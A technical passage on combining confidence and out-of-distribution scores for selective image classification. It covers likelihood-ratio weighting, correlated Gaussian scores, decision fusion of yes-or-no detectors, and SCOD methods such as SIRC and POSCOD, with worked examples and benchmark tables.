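The best combination adds the separate log-likelihood ratios, each with a weight of 1. A score that poorly separates correct predictions from incorrect ones needs no smaller weight, because its log-likelihood ratio already stays close to zero.

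An engineer has to check for independence separately within the group of right answers and the group of wrong answers, because useful scores are usually correlated across all inputs. Suppose two scores each average 2 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, with a variance of 1 within each group, and half of the answers are right. If the scores are independent within each group, their correlation across all inputs is 0.5. This correlation arises only because both scores respond to whether the answer is right, so it doesn't require a change to the weights.

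Correlation within the groups, however, can make the sum rank inputs wrongly. The extreme case is a score that enters the sum twice. Suppose an engineer adds two copies of a logit score and one independent distance score, all on the log-likelihood-ratio scale. A photograph with 1 on the logit score and 0 on the distance score should rank below a sketch with 0 and 1.5. But the sum ranks the photograph higher, with 2 against 1.5, because it counts the logit evidence twice.

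One duplicate often does little damage. If both scores are Gaussian with variance 1, and right answers average 1 point higher on each, the correct sum has an AUROC of 0.841 and the sum with the duplicate has 0.829. With ten copies of the logit score, the AUROC falls to 0.780, not much above the 0.760 of the logit score alone.

### Correlated Gaussian scores

Most pairs of scores lie between independence and duplication. Suppose the scores are Gaussian, with mean $\mu_c$ among right answers, mean $\mu_w$ among wrong answers and the same covariance matrix $C$ in both groups. Write $\Delta = \mu_c - \mu_w$ for the gap between the means. The log-likelihood ratio is then

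$$\log L(s) = \tfrac12 (s-\mu_w)^\top C^{-1}(s-\mu_w) - \tfrac12 (s-\mu_c)^\top C^{-1}(s-\mu_c).$$

Both products contain the term $s^\top C^{-1}s$, which cancels and leaves

$$\log L(s) = \Delta^\top C^{-1}\left(s - \frac{\mu_c+\mu_w}{2}\right).$$

The best combination is therefore a weighted sum with weights $C^{-1}\Delta$. For a sum with any weights $w$, the squared separation between the groups, measured in standard deviations, is

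$$D^2 = \frac{(w^\top\Delta)^2}{w^\top C w}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The $\sqrt2$ appears because the AUROC compares a random right answer with a random wrong one, and the difference between two independent scores has twice the variance of one. With the best weights, $D^2 = \Delta^\top C^{-1}\Delta$. Sewak, Siegfried and Hothorn (2026), in *Transformation Discriminant Analysis for Constructing Optimal Biomarker Combinations*, give the same weights and AUROC for combining blood markers into a diagnostic test.

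For two scores with variances of 1 and correlation $\rho$, inverting $C$ gives weights proportional to

$$(\Delta_1 - \rho\Delta_2,\;\; \Delta_2 - \rho\Delta_1).$$

Suppose right answers average 2 points higher on a logit score and 1 point higher on a distance score, and the correlation within each group is 0.8. The weights are proportional to $(2 - 0.8,\; 1 - 1.6) = (1.2, -0.6)$, or $(2, -1)$.

| Combination | Weights (logit, distance) | $D^2$ | AUROC |
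|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights | (2, −1) | 5 | 0.94 |
| Logit score alone | (1, 0) | 4 | 0.92 |
| Log-likelihood ratios added as if independent | (2, 1) | 3.05 | 0.89 |
| Equal weights | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 0.87 |
| Distance score alone | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.76 |

Adding the two log-likelihood ratios is worse than ignoring the distance score. The distance score helps, but only if the engineer subtracts it.

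The distance score gets a negative weight, even though it is higher on right answers, because a high distance score is evidence of an error once the logit score is known. If both means are set to zero for wrong answers, the logit and distance scores have means of 2 and 1 for right answers. Among inputs with a logit score of 2, the distance score averages 1 for right answers, since 2 is their average logit score. It averages 1.6 for wrong answers, because a logit score of 2 is unusually high for them and the two scores tend to be high together. For these inputs, the likelihood ratio is 12.2 if the distance score is 1, but only 2.3 if it is 2.

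In the next table, the gaps stay at 2 and 1 and only the correlation changes. The logit score by itself has an AUROC of 0.921 throughout.

| Correlation | Best weights | AUROC, best weights | AUROC, added as if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (5, 4) | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| 0 | (2, 1) | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| 0.2 | (3, 1) | 0.930 | 0.929 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.921 | 0.909 |
| 0.8 | (2, −1) | 0.943 | 0.892 |

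At a correlation of 0.5, the distance score adds nothing to the logit score, although its AUROC alone is 0.76. A sum weighted as if the scores were independent beats the logit score only when the correlation is below about 0.31. This fits Heng and Soh's results on CLIP, where summing a logit score and a distance score worked better than summing two distance scores built from the same features and examples.

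### When the covariances differ

If right and wrong answers have different covariance matrices $C_c$ and $C_w$, the terms in $s^\top C^{-1}s$ no longer cancel. The log-likelihood ratio then includes the quadratic term

$$-\tfrac12\, s^\top\bigl(C_c^{-1} - C_w^{-1}\bigr)s,$$

and no weighted sum reproduces it. The loss can be total. Suppose two scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups, but their correlation is 0.8 among right answers and −0.8 among wrong ones. Every weighted sum has an AUROC of 0.5. The log-likelihood ratio is $4.44\,s_1 s_2$, so the best selector accepts inputs on which both scores are high or both are low, and its AUROC is 0.90.

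In less extreme cases a weighted sum is useful, but no single set of weights is best. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (Meisner, Carone and colleagues, 2017) reviews the known results for Gaussian markers. If the covariance matrices are equal, the best weighted sum beats every other rule, linear or not, at every false positive rate. If they are proportional, one weighted sum still beats all other sums, but a nonlinear rule beats it. Otherwise, generally no weighted sum beats all the others at every false positive rate.

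Meisner and colleagues therefore choose the weights that maximise the true positive rate at one false positive rate, which the user sets in advance. A hospital that will accept at most 5% of wrong answers could do the same and ignore how the sum performs at 30%.

Scores may also not be Gaussian. Sewak and colleagues transform each marker with an increasing function so that its distribution is normal, and allow the correlations to differ between the sick and the healthy. They estimate the functions and correlations together and rank patients by the resulting likelihood ratio. For a selector, this would also remove much of the problem of scale, since the method would estimate a suitable transformation of MSP even if no one knew that log-odds are the right scale. The method still assumes that the transformed scores are jointly normal within each group.

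### Learning the weights from labelled examples

An engineer can also learn the weights without estimating any density. As with the full inputs, the log-odds of a right answer given the scores equal $\log L(s)$ plus a constant that depends only on the share of right answers, so they rank inputs the same way as the joint likelihood ratio. McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, used this argument for cancer screening to show that the risk score, the probability of disease given several markers, has the highest possible ROC curve at every point. They concluded that standard regression methods for yes-or-no outcomes can estimate the weights, at least in large samples.

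The usual choice is logistic regression, which fits the log-odds of a right answer with a weighted sum $b_0 + b_1s_1 + \dots + b_ms_m$. It is fitted to the scores of labelled inputs, each marked by whether the classifier was right. If $\log L(s)$ is linear in the scores, the fitted weights approach the best weights as the sample grows. In the worked example, they would approach 3.33 and −1.67. For two scores, $b_2/b_1$ serves as the combination weight $\lambda$, provided $b_1$ is positive.

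This method accounts for the scores' units, quality and correlation together, whereas matching magnitudes does not reliably account for any of them. It also works when errors are rare, because the data can include every wrong answer and only a sample of the right ones. This sampling changes only the constant $b_0$, which does not affect the ranking.

The regression needs examples that were not used to build the scores. Δ-KNN compares an input's distances to stored examples that the classifier got right and to stored examples that it got wrong. A stored example is at distance zero from itself, so Δ-KNN would separate right from wrong perfectly on the stored examples, and the regression would give Δ-KNN far too much weight.

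Logistic regression also cannot fit the quadratic term unless someone adds squares and products of the scores as inputs. Sewak and colleagues cite a result that, when the scores are Gaussian with equal covariances, logistic regression is two-thirds as efficient as estimating the means and the covariance matrix directly, so it needs about 50% more examples for the same precision. Its advantage is that it doesn't need the scores to be Gaussian.

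One can also choose the weights that maximise the AUROC on the labelled examples. *Combining predictors for classification* notes that this finds the right weights in large samples even if the risk is an unknown increasing function of the weighted sum, whereas logistic regression assumes a particular function.

Learned weights are right only for the mix of inputs in the labelled sample, and negative weights are especially sensitive to changes in that mix. Suppose an engineer learns the weights (2, −1) on photographs, where the correlation is 0.8, and paintings then lower it to 0.2 without changing the gaps. The AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.85, while the logit score alone would still have 0.92. Forbidding negative weights avoids this drop but gives up the extra 0.02 on photographs.

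### Fusing two shift detectors

DUO, a method for detecting out-of-distribution images, uses the same algebra and forbids negative weights. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, start from a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. They add noise to an input, let the network remove it, and compute two scores, both higher for inputs that look shifted:

- Reconstruction error is the squared difference between the original image and the cleaned one.
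- Sensitivity measures how strongly the features in a middle layer respond to small changes in the noisy image.

Reconstruction error can fail badly because some shifted images are easy to clean. Images of house numbers, for example, are often plainer than the photographs the network was trained on.

Javid and colleagues rescale both scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on in-distribution images, and add them with weights $\gamma$ for reconstruction and $1-\gamma$ for sensitivity. Their fusion theorem concerns the standardised mean gap

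$$d(S) = \frac{E_{\text{out}}[S] - E_{\text{in}}[S]}{\sqrt{\text{Var}_{\text{in}}(S)}}.$$

Let $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_J$ be the gaps for reconstruction and sensitivity, and $\rho$ their correlation on in-distribution images. Among all weighted sums, the one with weights $C^{-1}\Delta$ has the largest squared gap. Sensitivity alone has a squared gap of $\Delta_J^2$, and adding reconstruction error with the best weight raises it by

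$$\frac{(\Delta_R - \rho\Delta_J)^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

If the gap is 2 for sensitivity and 1 for reconstruction, and the correlation is 0.8, the gain is 0.36/0.36 = 1 and the total is 5, as before.

The theorem doesn't assume Gaussian scores, but its guarantee is weaker than the Neyman–Pearson lemma's. It applies only to weighted sums, and it maximises a gap between means, which need not give the best ranking. The gap depends on the shifted images only through their average score, so a few extreme values can dominate it.

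Suppose score A averages 30 on 10% of shifted images and 0 on the rest, while score B averages 2 on all shifted images. Both average 0 on in-distribution images. Within each of these groups, the scores are independent Gaussians with a variance of 1. The mean gaps are 3 for A and 2 for B, so the theorem's weights are (3, 2). The weighted sum has an AUROC of 0.81, although B alone has 0.92. The theorem guarantees that the best sum is at least as good as either score in terms of $d$, but not in terms of AUROC. If the scores are jointly Gaussian with the same covariance on shifted and in-distribution images, $d$ and AUROC rank the scores and their weighted sums in the same order.

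The theorem also requires the gaps for the actual shift, which nobody knows in advance. Javid and colleagues instead use the gaps they measure after rotating in-distribution images or flipping them upside down. They compute one weight for each in-distribution dataset and use it for every shift. If the formula gives a negative weight, they use only the score with the larger gap.

The tests of DUO used twelve pairs of datasets, drawn from four image datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs), SVHN (house numbers) and CelebA (faces). The table gives AUROC, with the in-distribution dataset named first.

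| Test | Sensitivity alone | Reconstruction alone | Equal weights | DUO's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 pairs | 0.856 | 0.704 | 0.887 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.988 | 0.148 | 0.956 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.899 | 0.122 | 0.679 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-100, faces | 0.501 | 0.697 | 0.614 | 0.544 |
| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | 0.861 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.995 |

The strongest rival method, EigenScore, averaged 0.838. Combining the scores raised the average by 0.041 over sensitivity alone. Equal weights achieved all but 0.010 of that gain, and DUO's choice of weight added the rest. Adding scores helps most when they are negatively correlated, as they were on all four in-distribution datasets, with correlations from −0.10 to −0.37.

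DUO beat both of its component scores on seven of the twelve pairs and did worse than the better one on four. The results were mixed because no single weight suits every shift. In the table's two CIFAR-100 rows, reconstruction error ranks house numbers in the wrong order but is the only useful score for faces. Rotated photographs could not reveal this conflict because they resemble neither house numbers nor faces.

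Javid and colleagues also checked how well the Gaussian formula $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$ predicts the AUROC with the gaps measured on the real shifts. Over 14 pairs, its average error was 0.037, almost as large as DUO's gain from combining the scores. The formula is a reasonable guide to whether combining scores will help a lot, but not to small differences between weights.

### Yes-or-no detectors

Some detectors output only a decision. Engineers studied how to combine such decisions for networks of sensors, such as radars, that often could not send all their raw measurements to a central station. The same mathematics applies to a selector that receives votes to accept or reject an answer.

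Suppose detector $i$ accepts a share $a_i$ of right answers and a share $b_i$ of wrong ones, and the detectors are independent within each group. A vote to accept contributes $\log(a_i/b_i)$ to the log-likelihood ratio, and a vote to reject contributes $\log\bigl((1-a_i)/(1-b_i)\bigr)$. The difference between the two is the weight of the detector's vote:

$$\log\frac{a_i(1-b_i)}{b_i(1-a_i)}.$$

Chair and Varshney derived this weighted vote in 1986, as Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) recount in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*. A detector that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones has a weight of 5.9, and one that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a weight of 2.8. The better detector therefore outweighs two of the weaker ones but not three.

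Chair and Varshney set the threshold from prior probabilities and costs. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) instead sets it from a tolerated false alarm rate, as Neyman and Pearson did. In one of its examples, four independent sensors each detect 95% of signals and raise false alarms 5% of the time. If the central station requires at least two sensors to report a signal, it detects 99.95% of signals with a false alarm rate of 1.4%.

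Votes discard information, however. If the sensors sent their raw Gaussian measurements, the station could detect 99.98% of signals with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At the same 1.4% false alarm rate as voting, it would miss about 6 signals in a million, compared with about 480 for voting. An engineer who has the scores behind the votes should therefore combine the scores.

When detectors are correlated, the weighted vote is no longer optimal in general. *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar, 2007) gives a method that does not need independence. It counts how often each of the $2^n$ possible vote patterns from $n$ detectors occurs among right and wrong answers. It then computes each pattern's joint likelihood ratio from these counts instead of from densities, and accepts patterns in order from the highest ratio down. By the lemma, no other way of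 combining the votes has a higher ROC curve at any point.

In one of the paper's examples, detector A accepts 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, while detector B accepts 42.5% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The table labels the example's two classes as right and wrong answers.

| Votes | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts, B rejects | 0.375 | 0.10 | 3.75 |
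| Both accept | 0.325 | 0.10 | 3.25 |
| Both reject | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| A rejects, B accepts | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

On its own, B is slightly better than chance, but B's vote to accept lowers the ratio however A votes. This corresponds to the negative weight for Gaussian scores. If the selector may accept 10% of wrong answers, the best rule accepts an input when A accepts and B rejects, and keeps 37.5% of the right answers. Requiring both detectors to accept keeps only 32.5%.

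Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* introduces an older method, the ROC convex hull. The method plots every detector as a point on the ROC plot, along with the rules "accept nothing" and "accept everything", and stretches a line over the top of the points. A selector can reach any point on the line by choosing at random between the rules at the ends of the segment containing it. In the example, a selector that uses A half the time and rejects every answer the rest of the time accepts 10% of wrong answers and 35% of right ones.

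The hull is a safe way to choose between detectors, but it never combines two votes on the same input. If two independent detectors each accept 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, requiring both votes keeps 64% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones. The hull keeps only 16% of right answers when it accepts 4% of wrong ones. Barreno and colleagues proved that, with independent detectors, the rule requiring all votes and the rule requiring any one vote both lie strictly above the hull. The hull is optimal in the special case where the detectors are nested, meaning a stricter one never accepts what a laxer one rejects, and where the likelihood ratio rises with the number of votes to accept. Different thresholds on one well-ordered score meet both conditions.

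Another of their examples has a useful rule that no weighted vote can express. One detector accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the other accepts 70% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The rule accepts an input whenever the two detectors agree, even if both vote to reject it. They agree on 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so the rule accepts those percentages. At the same 20% of wrong answers, the hull accepts only 30% of right ones. A weighted vote can't match the rule because it would have to accept an input with two votes to accept or none, but reject an input with one.

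Barreno and colleagues tested their method with five classifiers on four standard datasets. They learned the order of the patterns on training data, and on test data the combined ROC curve was above those of all five classifiers. The main obstacle is the number of patterns, which doubles with each added classifier. Combining twenty classifiers took less than a minute, but Barreno and colleagues estimate that thirty would take over 12 hours and forty almost a year and a half. Too little labelled data becomes a problem before computing time does, because twenty classifiers have about a million possible patterns and most would never occur in a labelled sample.

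For two or three scores, the same method is practical without any assumption about their distribution. With two scores, an engineer can divide each into ten ranges and count right and wrong answers in each cell of the 10-by-10 grid. The counts would be fairly reliable with a few thousand labelled errors, but with only a few dozen, most cells would contain no errors. Logistic regression would then be safer, because it fits only three numbers for two scores.

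## Adding ratios when there are two reasons to reject

A deployed classifier can be wrong on an input for two reasons. The input may be hard, like a zebra half hidden in grass, or it may be foreign, meaning that it belongs to a class the classifier does not know, like a stray dog shown to a classifier of wild species. A labelled sample of zebras and antelopes contains hard inputs but no foreign ones, so weights learned from it cannot balance the two reasons for rejecting an input.

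Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, named the task of rejecting both misclassified and foreign inputs SCOD. They showed that a score can get better at detecting foreign inputs while getting worse at SCOD. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, with photographs of unfamiliar plants and animals as foreign inputs, a score called Energy detected the foreign images better than MSP did. It did so by giving misclassified familiar images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones, which helps a shift detector but makes it harder for a selector to reject the misclassified images.

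### A mixture of bad inputs

Count every answer to a foreign input as wrong. The wrong answers then come from two sources, so their density is a mixture. Write $p_e$ for the density of familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and $\omega$ for their share of all wrong answers. Then

$$\frac{p_w(x)}{p_c(x)} = \omega\,\frac{p_e(x)}{p_c(x)} + (1-\omega)\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_c(x)}.$$

This ratio has $p_w$ in the numerator, so a higher value means a riskier input, as with the other scores in this section. Either fault alone makes an input bad, so the densities add and the ratio is a weighted sum of two likelihood ratios. Their logarithms would add instead if the two were independent pieces of evidence about the same question, because the densities would then multiply.

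Suppose half of the wrong answers in the park are on familiar animals and half are on foreign ones.

| Picture | $p_e/p_c$ | $p_{\text{out}}/p_c$ | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra half hidden in grass | 8 | 0.05 | 4.03 | 0.40 |
| Stray dog in the open | 0.05 | 8 | 4.03 | 0.40 |
| Zebra slightly out of focus | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The hidden zebra and the dog are each about four times as common among wrong answers as among right ones, and the selector should reject them first. Adding logarithms ranks inputs by the product of the ratios, which puts the blurred zebra first. No weight on the second logarithm corrects this, because the hidden zebra ranks above the blurred one only if the weight is below 0.69, and the dog does only if it is above 1.44.

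An engineer who has the two log-ratios can still combine them correctly by exponentiating them, computing the weighted sum, and taking its logarithm. The result exceeds the logarithm of the larger weighted term by at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so using that logarithm alone is a reasonable shortcut.

### The lemma with more than one constraint

A user may also want to limit hard and foreign inputs separately. The generalised Neyman–Pearson lemma covers such cases. Let $a(x)$ again be the probability of accepting $x$, and suppose the goal is to minimise $\int a f_0$ while keeping $\int a f_1$ at or above one limit and $\int a f_2$ at or below another. Consider a selector $a^*$ that accepts where

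$$f_0(x) + k_2 f_2(x) < k_1 f_1(x)$$

and rejects where the inequality is reversed, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ not negative. If $a^*$ meets both limits exactly, no selector that respects them does better.

The proof extends the earlier one for randomised selectors. For any rival $a$ and every input,

$$\bigl(a(x) - a^*(x)\bigr)\bigl(f_0(x) + k_2 f_2(x) - k_1 f_1(x)\bigr) \ge 0,$$

for the same reason as before. Integrating shows that the rival's extra $f_0$ is at least $k_1$ times its extra $f_1$ minus $k_2$ times its extra $f_2$. A rival that respects the limits has at least as much $f_1$ as $a^*$ and at most as much $f_2$, so it cannot have less $f_0$. Each further constraint adds another weighted density to the inequality.

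*Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2023) applies the lemma to bank loans. The bank limits both the share of defaulters it approves and the gap between two social groups in how often it turns away applicants who would have repaid. In one example, when the only limit was to approve at most 10% of defaulters, the best rule turned away 19.5% of applicants who would have repaid, with a gap of 24 percentage points between the groups. Also limiting the gap to 10 points required a separate threshold for each group and raised the share turned away to 26.2%.

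To apply the lemma to SCOD, let $r(x)$ be the conditional error, the probability that the classifier is wrong on $x$ if $x$ is familiar, and let $g(x) = p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$. The accepted errors on familiar inputs have density $f_0 = r\,p_{\text{in}}$. A user who wants to accept enough familiar inputs and not too many foreign ones has $f_1 = p_{\text{in}}$ and $f_2 = p_{\text{out}}$. Dividing the inequality by $p_{\text{in}}$ gives the rule: accept when

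$$r(x) + k_2\, g(x) < k_1.$$

Průša and Franc (2024), in *Constrained Binary Decision Making*, proved the converse for two constraints, namely that every optimal selector has this form, except at inputs exactly on the threshold and on sets of inputs with probability zero. They left open whether it holds with more constraints. They also showed that limiting the share of foreign inputs among all accepted ones leads to the same kind of sum. In each case an engineer can tune the weight and the threshold on held-out data, which is much easier than searching over all selectors.

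### The optimal score with a cost for foreign inputs

Franc and colleagues studied a version in which the user sets a cost for foreign inputs instead of a limit. The user chooses a cost $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 (not the false rejection rate of earlier sections) and a minimum share $\text{tpr}_{\min}$ of familiar inputs to accept. The selector should then minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\int a\,r\,p_{\text{in}}}{\int a\,p_{\text{in}}} + \alpha\int a\,p_{\text{out}}.$$

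The fraction is the selective risk on familiar inputs, and the last integral is the share of foreign inputs that the selector accepts.

An optimal selector need never accept more than the required share of familiar inputs. If it did, it could reject some of the accepted inputs at random. This would leave the selective risk unchanged and could only lower the share of foreign inputs accepted. The denominator is therefore $\text{tpr}_{\min}$, and the objective becomes

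$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\text{tpr}_{\min}}\int a(x)\left(r(x) + \frac{\alpha\,\text{tpr}_{\min}}{1-\alpha}\,g(x)\right)p_{\text{in}}(x)\,dx.$$

The best way to accept a fixed share of familiar inputs is to take those with the lowest values of the bracket. The optimal score is therefore

$$s(x) = r(x) + \frac{\alpha\,\text{tpr}_{\min}}{1-\alpha}\,g(x),$$

with $s(x) = g(x)$ if $\alpha = 1$. This is Theorem 2 of Franc and colleagues. It holds for any fixed classifier, however inaccurate.

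Take $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\text{tpr}_{\min} = 0.9$, so that the weight on $g$ is 0.9.

| Input | $r$ | $g$ | Sum, $r + 0.9g$ | Product, $rg$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

The optimal score rejects A before B, and the product reverses that order. The classifier would almost certainly be right on A if A were familiar, which makes one factor small, so the product gives A a low risk even though A could easily be foreign. In the extreme case, an input with $r = 0$ has a product of zero however foreign it is, so a selector using the product would accept it first.

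The order also depends on the user's preferences. When the weight is below 0.56, which corresponds to $\alpha$ below about 0.38, the sum rejects B first too.

### What each rejection costs

Franc and colleagues limit only the rejection of familiar inputs, without penalizing the rejection of foreign ones. Their solution therefore does not depend on how common foreign inputs are, which the user may not know and may change over time. Narasimhan and colleagues instead limit the share of all inputs that the selector rejects. This suits a hospital where a radiologist has to read every rejected scan, whether familiar or foreign.

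Let $\rho$ be the share of foreign inputs and $c$ the cost that the user assigns to accepting them. The optimal rule of Narasimhan and colleagues rejects when

$$(1-c)\,r(x) + (c - k\rho)\,g(x) > k(1-\rho).$$

The constant $k$ acts as a penalty for each rejection, and the engineer tunes it until the selector meets its budget. As before, the rule compares a weighted sum of $r$ and $g$ with a threshold. But the weight on $g$ also depends on $k$, so that weight changes with the budget.

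A single score still covers all budgets. Moving the terms with $k$ to one side turns the rule into

$$\frac{(1-c)\,r(x) + c\,g(x)}{(1-\rho) + \rho\,g(x)} > k.$$

The numerator is the harm that rejecting inputs like $x$ prevents, and the denominator is how much of the budget rejecting them uses. If $c = \rho$, so that accepting a foreign input is as harmful as an error on a familiar one, the left-hand side is the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong. The rule of Narasimhan and colleagues is then Chow's rule, which ranks inputs by $p_w/p_c$.

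To write this ranking in terms of $r$ and $g$, let $\kappa = \rho/(1-\rho)$ be the number of foreign inputs per familiar one. For each familiar input at $x$ there are $\kappa g(x)$ foreign ones, all with wrong answers, so the odds of a wrong answer are

$$\frac{r(x) + \kappa\, g(x)}{1 - r(x)}.$$

The numerator has the form of Franc and colleagues' optimal score, with weight $\kappa$, but dividing by the denominator can change the order of the inputs. Suppose foreign and familiar inputs are equally common, so $\kappa = 1$, and consider 100 familiar inputs like A and 100 like B, along with the foreign inputs that resemble them.

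| | Inputs like A | Inputs like B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | 100 | 100 |
| Foreign inputs | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong answers that rejecting them removes | 105 | 70 |
| Removed per familiar input rejected | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Removed per input rejected | 0.525 | 0.583 |
| Removed per right answer lost | 1.11 | 1.40 |

The optimal selector rejects A first if the constraint limits only rejections of familiar inputs, and B first if it limits all rejections or the right answers lost. Limiting all rejections and limiting lost right answers always give the same order, because one ranks inputs by the probability of a wrong answer and the other by the corresponding odds.

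The two rankings differ little for a strict selector. If it accepts inputs whose odds of a wrong answer are at most $t$, its boundary is

$$r(x) + \frac{\kappa}{1+t}\,g(x) = \frac{t}{1+t}.$$

This is a straight line in $r$ and $g$, but its slope depends on the threshold. The weight on $g$ is $0.91\kappa$ at $t = 0.1$, close to the fixed weight $\kappa$, but only $0.5\kappa$ at $t = 1$. A and B, the inputs on which the two rules differ, are more likely wrong than right, so a strict selector would reject them under either rule.

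### SIRC, a nonlinear combination

Before anyone had derived these rules, Xia and Bouganis proposed a combination called SIRC. With MSP as the main score and a second score $s_2$ that is lower for foreign inputs, SIRC measures risk by

$$\bigl(1-\text{MSP}(x)\bigr)\Bigl(1 + e^{-b\,(s_2(x)-a)}\Bigr).$$

They set $a$ to three standard deviations below the mean of $s_2$ on familiar data, and $b$ to one over that standard deviation. This multiplies an input's risk by 1.05 if its $s_2$ is average, by 2 if it is three standard deviations below average, and by 21 if it is six below. Most familiar inputs therefore keep nearly the same order as under MSP, while very unusual ones move towards rejection.

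For $s_2$ they used either the $L_1$ norm of the features (the sum of their absolute values) or a residual score, which measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions in which familiar data vary. They expected neither to help separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding such a score to MSP would detect more foreign inputs but make right and wrong answers on familiar inputs harder to tell apart. Multiplying MSP by $s_2$ had another drawback, because adding a constant to $s_2$ would change the ranking.

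SIRC has the weakness of a product, however. Suppose its inputs are perfect, so that $1 - \text{MSP}$ equals $r$ and the exponential term equals $m\,g$ for some constant $m$. The score is then

$$r(x)\bigl(1 + m\,g(x)\bigr) = r(x) + m\,r(x)\,g(x).$$

SIRC's second term has a factor $r$ that the optimal sum does not. SIRC's score is $0.05 + 0.05m$ for A and $0.50 + 0.10m$ for B, so it rejects B first for every positive $m$, even when the user considers foreign inputs very harmful. Franc and colleagues and Narasimhan and colleagues both point out that SIRC does not have the optimal form.

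### Estimating the ratio on the right scale

The optimal sum needs $g$ to have the right scale as well as the right ranking, because doubling every value of $g$ would preserve the ranking but double the weight of $g$ against $r$.

A classifier that distinguishes training inputs from unlabelled deployment inputs can estimate $\rho g + (1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ here is the share of foreign inputs in the deployment sample. The added constant only shifts the threshold, but the factor $\rho$ changes the weight on $g$, so the engineer has to estimate $\rho$ too. Some data like this deployment sample are necessary, because familiar data alone cannot guarantee a near-optimal selector for every shift.

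Franc and colleagues propose a method called POSCOD.

1. Train the ordinary classifier on labelled familiar inputs, and use $1 - \text{MSP}$ as the estimate of $r$.
2. Train a second model on the classifier's features to tell the $n_I$ familiar training inputs from $n_U$ unlabelled deployment inputs.
3. Read $\rho$ off the second model, and use it to put the estimate of $g$ on the right scale.
4. Add the two estimates with the optimal weight, and set the threshold on familiar data so that the selector accepts the required share.

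The third step works because the odds that an input came from the deployment sample are

$$\frac{n_U}{n_I}\bigl(\rho\,g(x) + 1-\rho\bigr),$$

and these can never fall below $(n_U/n_I)(1-\rho)$. If the samples are equally large and half of the deployment inputs are foreign, the floor is 0.5. Even an input that is certainly familiar has a one-in-three chance of coming from the deployment sample. Standard logistic regression has no such floor, so its odds can fall to zero. POSCOD's second model, a "corrected sigmoid", adds a floor and learns its height from the data, which reveals $\rho$.

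The model is exact if familiar and foreign features are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix. Learning $\rho$ also requires that the foreign distribution is not partly made up of the familiar one. Narasimhan and colleagues instead estimate the same quantity by averaging the model's estimated ratio over a set of inputs known to be familiar, where $g$ should be zero.

### How the optimal sum performed

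Franc and colleagues tested the combinations on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with five sets of foreign images. One of these, SSB-hard, contains unknown classes that resemble ImageNet classes. The table gives, in per cent, the area under the curve of the SCOD objective against the share of familiar inputs accepted, with $\alpha = 0.5$ (lower is better). All rows except MSP and POSCOD use a ratio estimated from labelled foreign examples, which an engineer would rarely have.

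| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 | 11.05 |
| Ratio alone | 14.14 | 14.04 | 11.22 | 11.75 | 14.00 |
| SIRC, default settings | 13.24 | 10.94 | 6.39 | 10.49 | 8.59 |
| Sum, optimal weight formula | 6.10 | 8.05 | 4.35 | 4.48 | 7.37 |
| SIRC, tuned on test data | 6.59 | 6.61 | 4.78 | 7.45 | 6.21 |
| Sum, tuned on test data | 5.88 | 6.67 | 4.04 | 4.23 | 5.82 |
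| POSCOD | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |

With each method's prescribed settings, the sum beats SIRC on all five sets, and on SSB-hard it more than halves the area. Neither MSP nor the ratio alone comes close, as we would expect if inputs can be bad for two separate reasons.

Much of SIRC's deficit comes from its settings rather than its formula. When Franc and colleagues tuned both methods on the test data, the sum's lead on SSB-hard shrank from 7.14 to 0.71, and SIRC was slightly ahead on NINCO. Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC's default settings for ordinary scores, not for a likelihood ratio. But nobody can tune on the test data in practice, so the sum has an advantage in having a formula for its weight.

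POSCOD did better on four of the five sets than the sum that used labelled foreign examples, although POSCOD's foreign examples were unlabelled and made up only half of its deployment sample. The corrected sigmoid helped the sum, since replacing it with standard logistic regression raised the sum's area on every set, to 7.28 on SSB-hard. SIRC's area on iNaturalist was then lower than the sum's, at 4.34 against 5.15.

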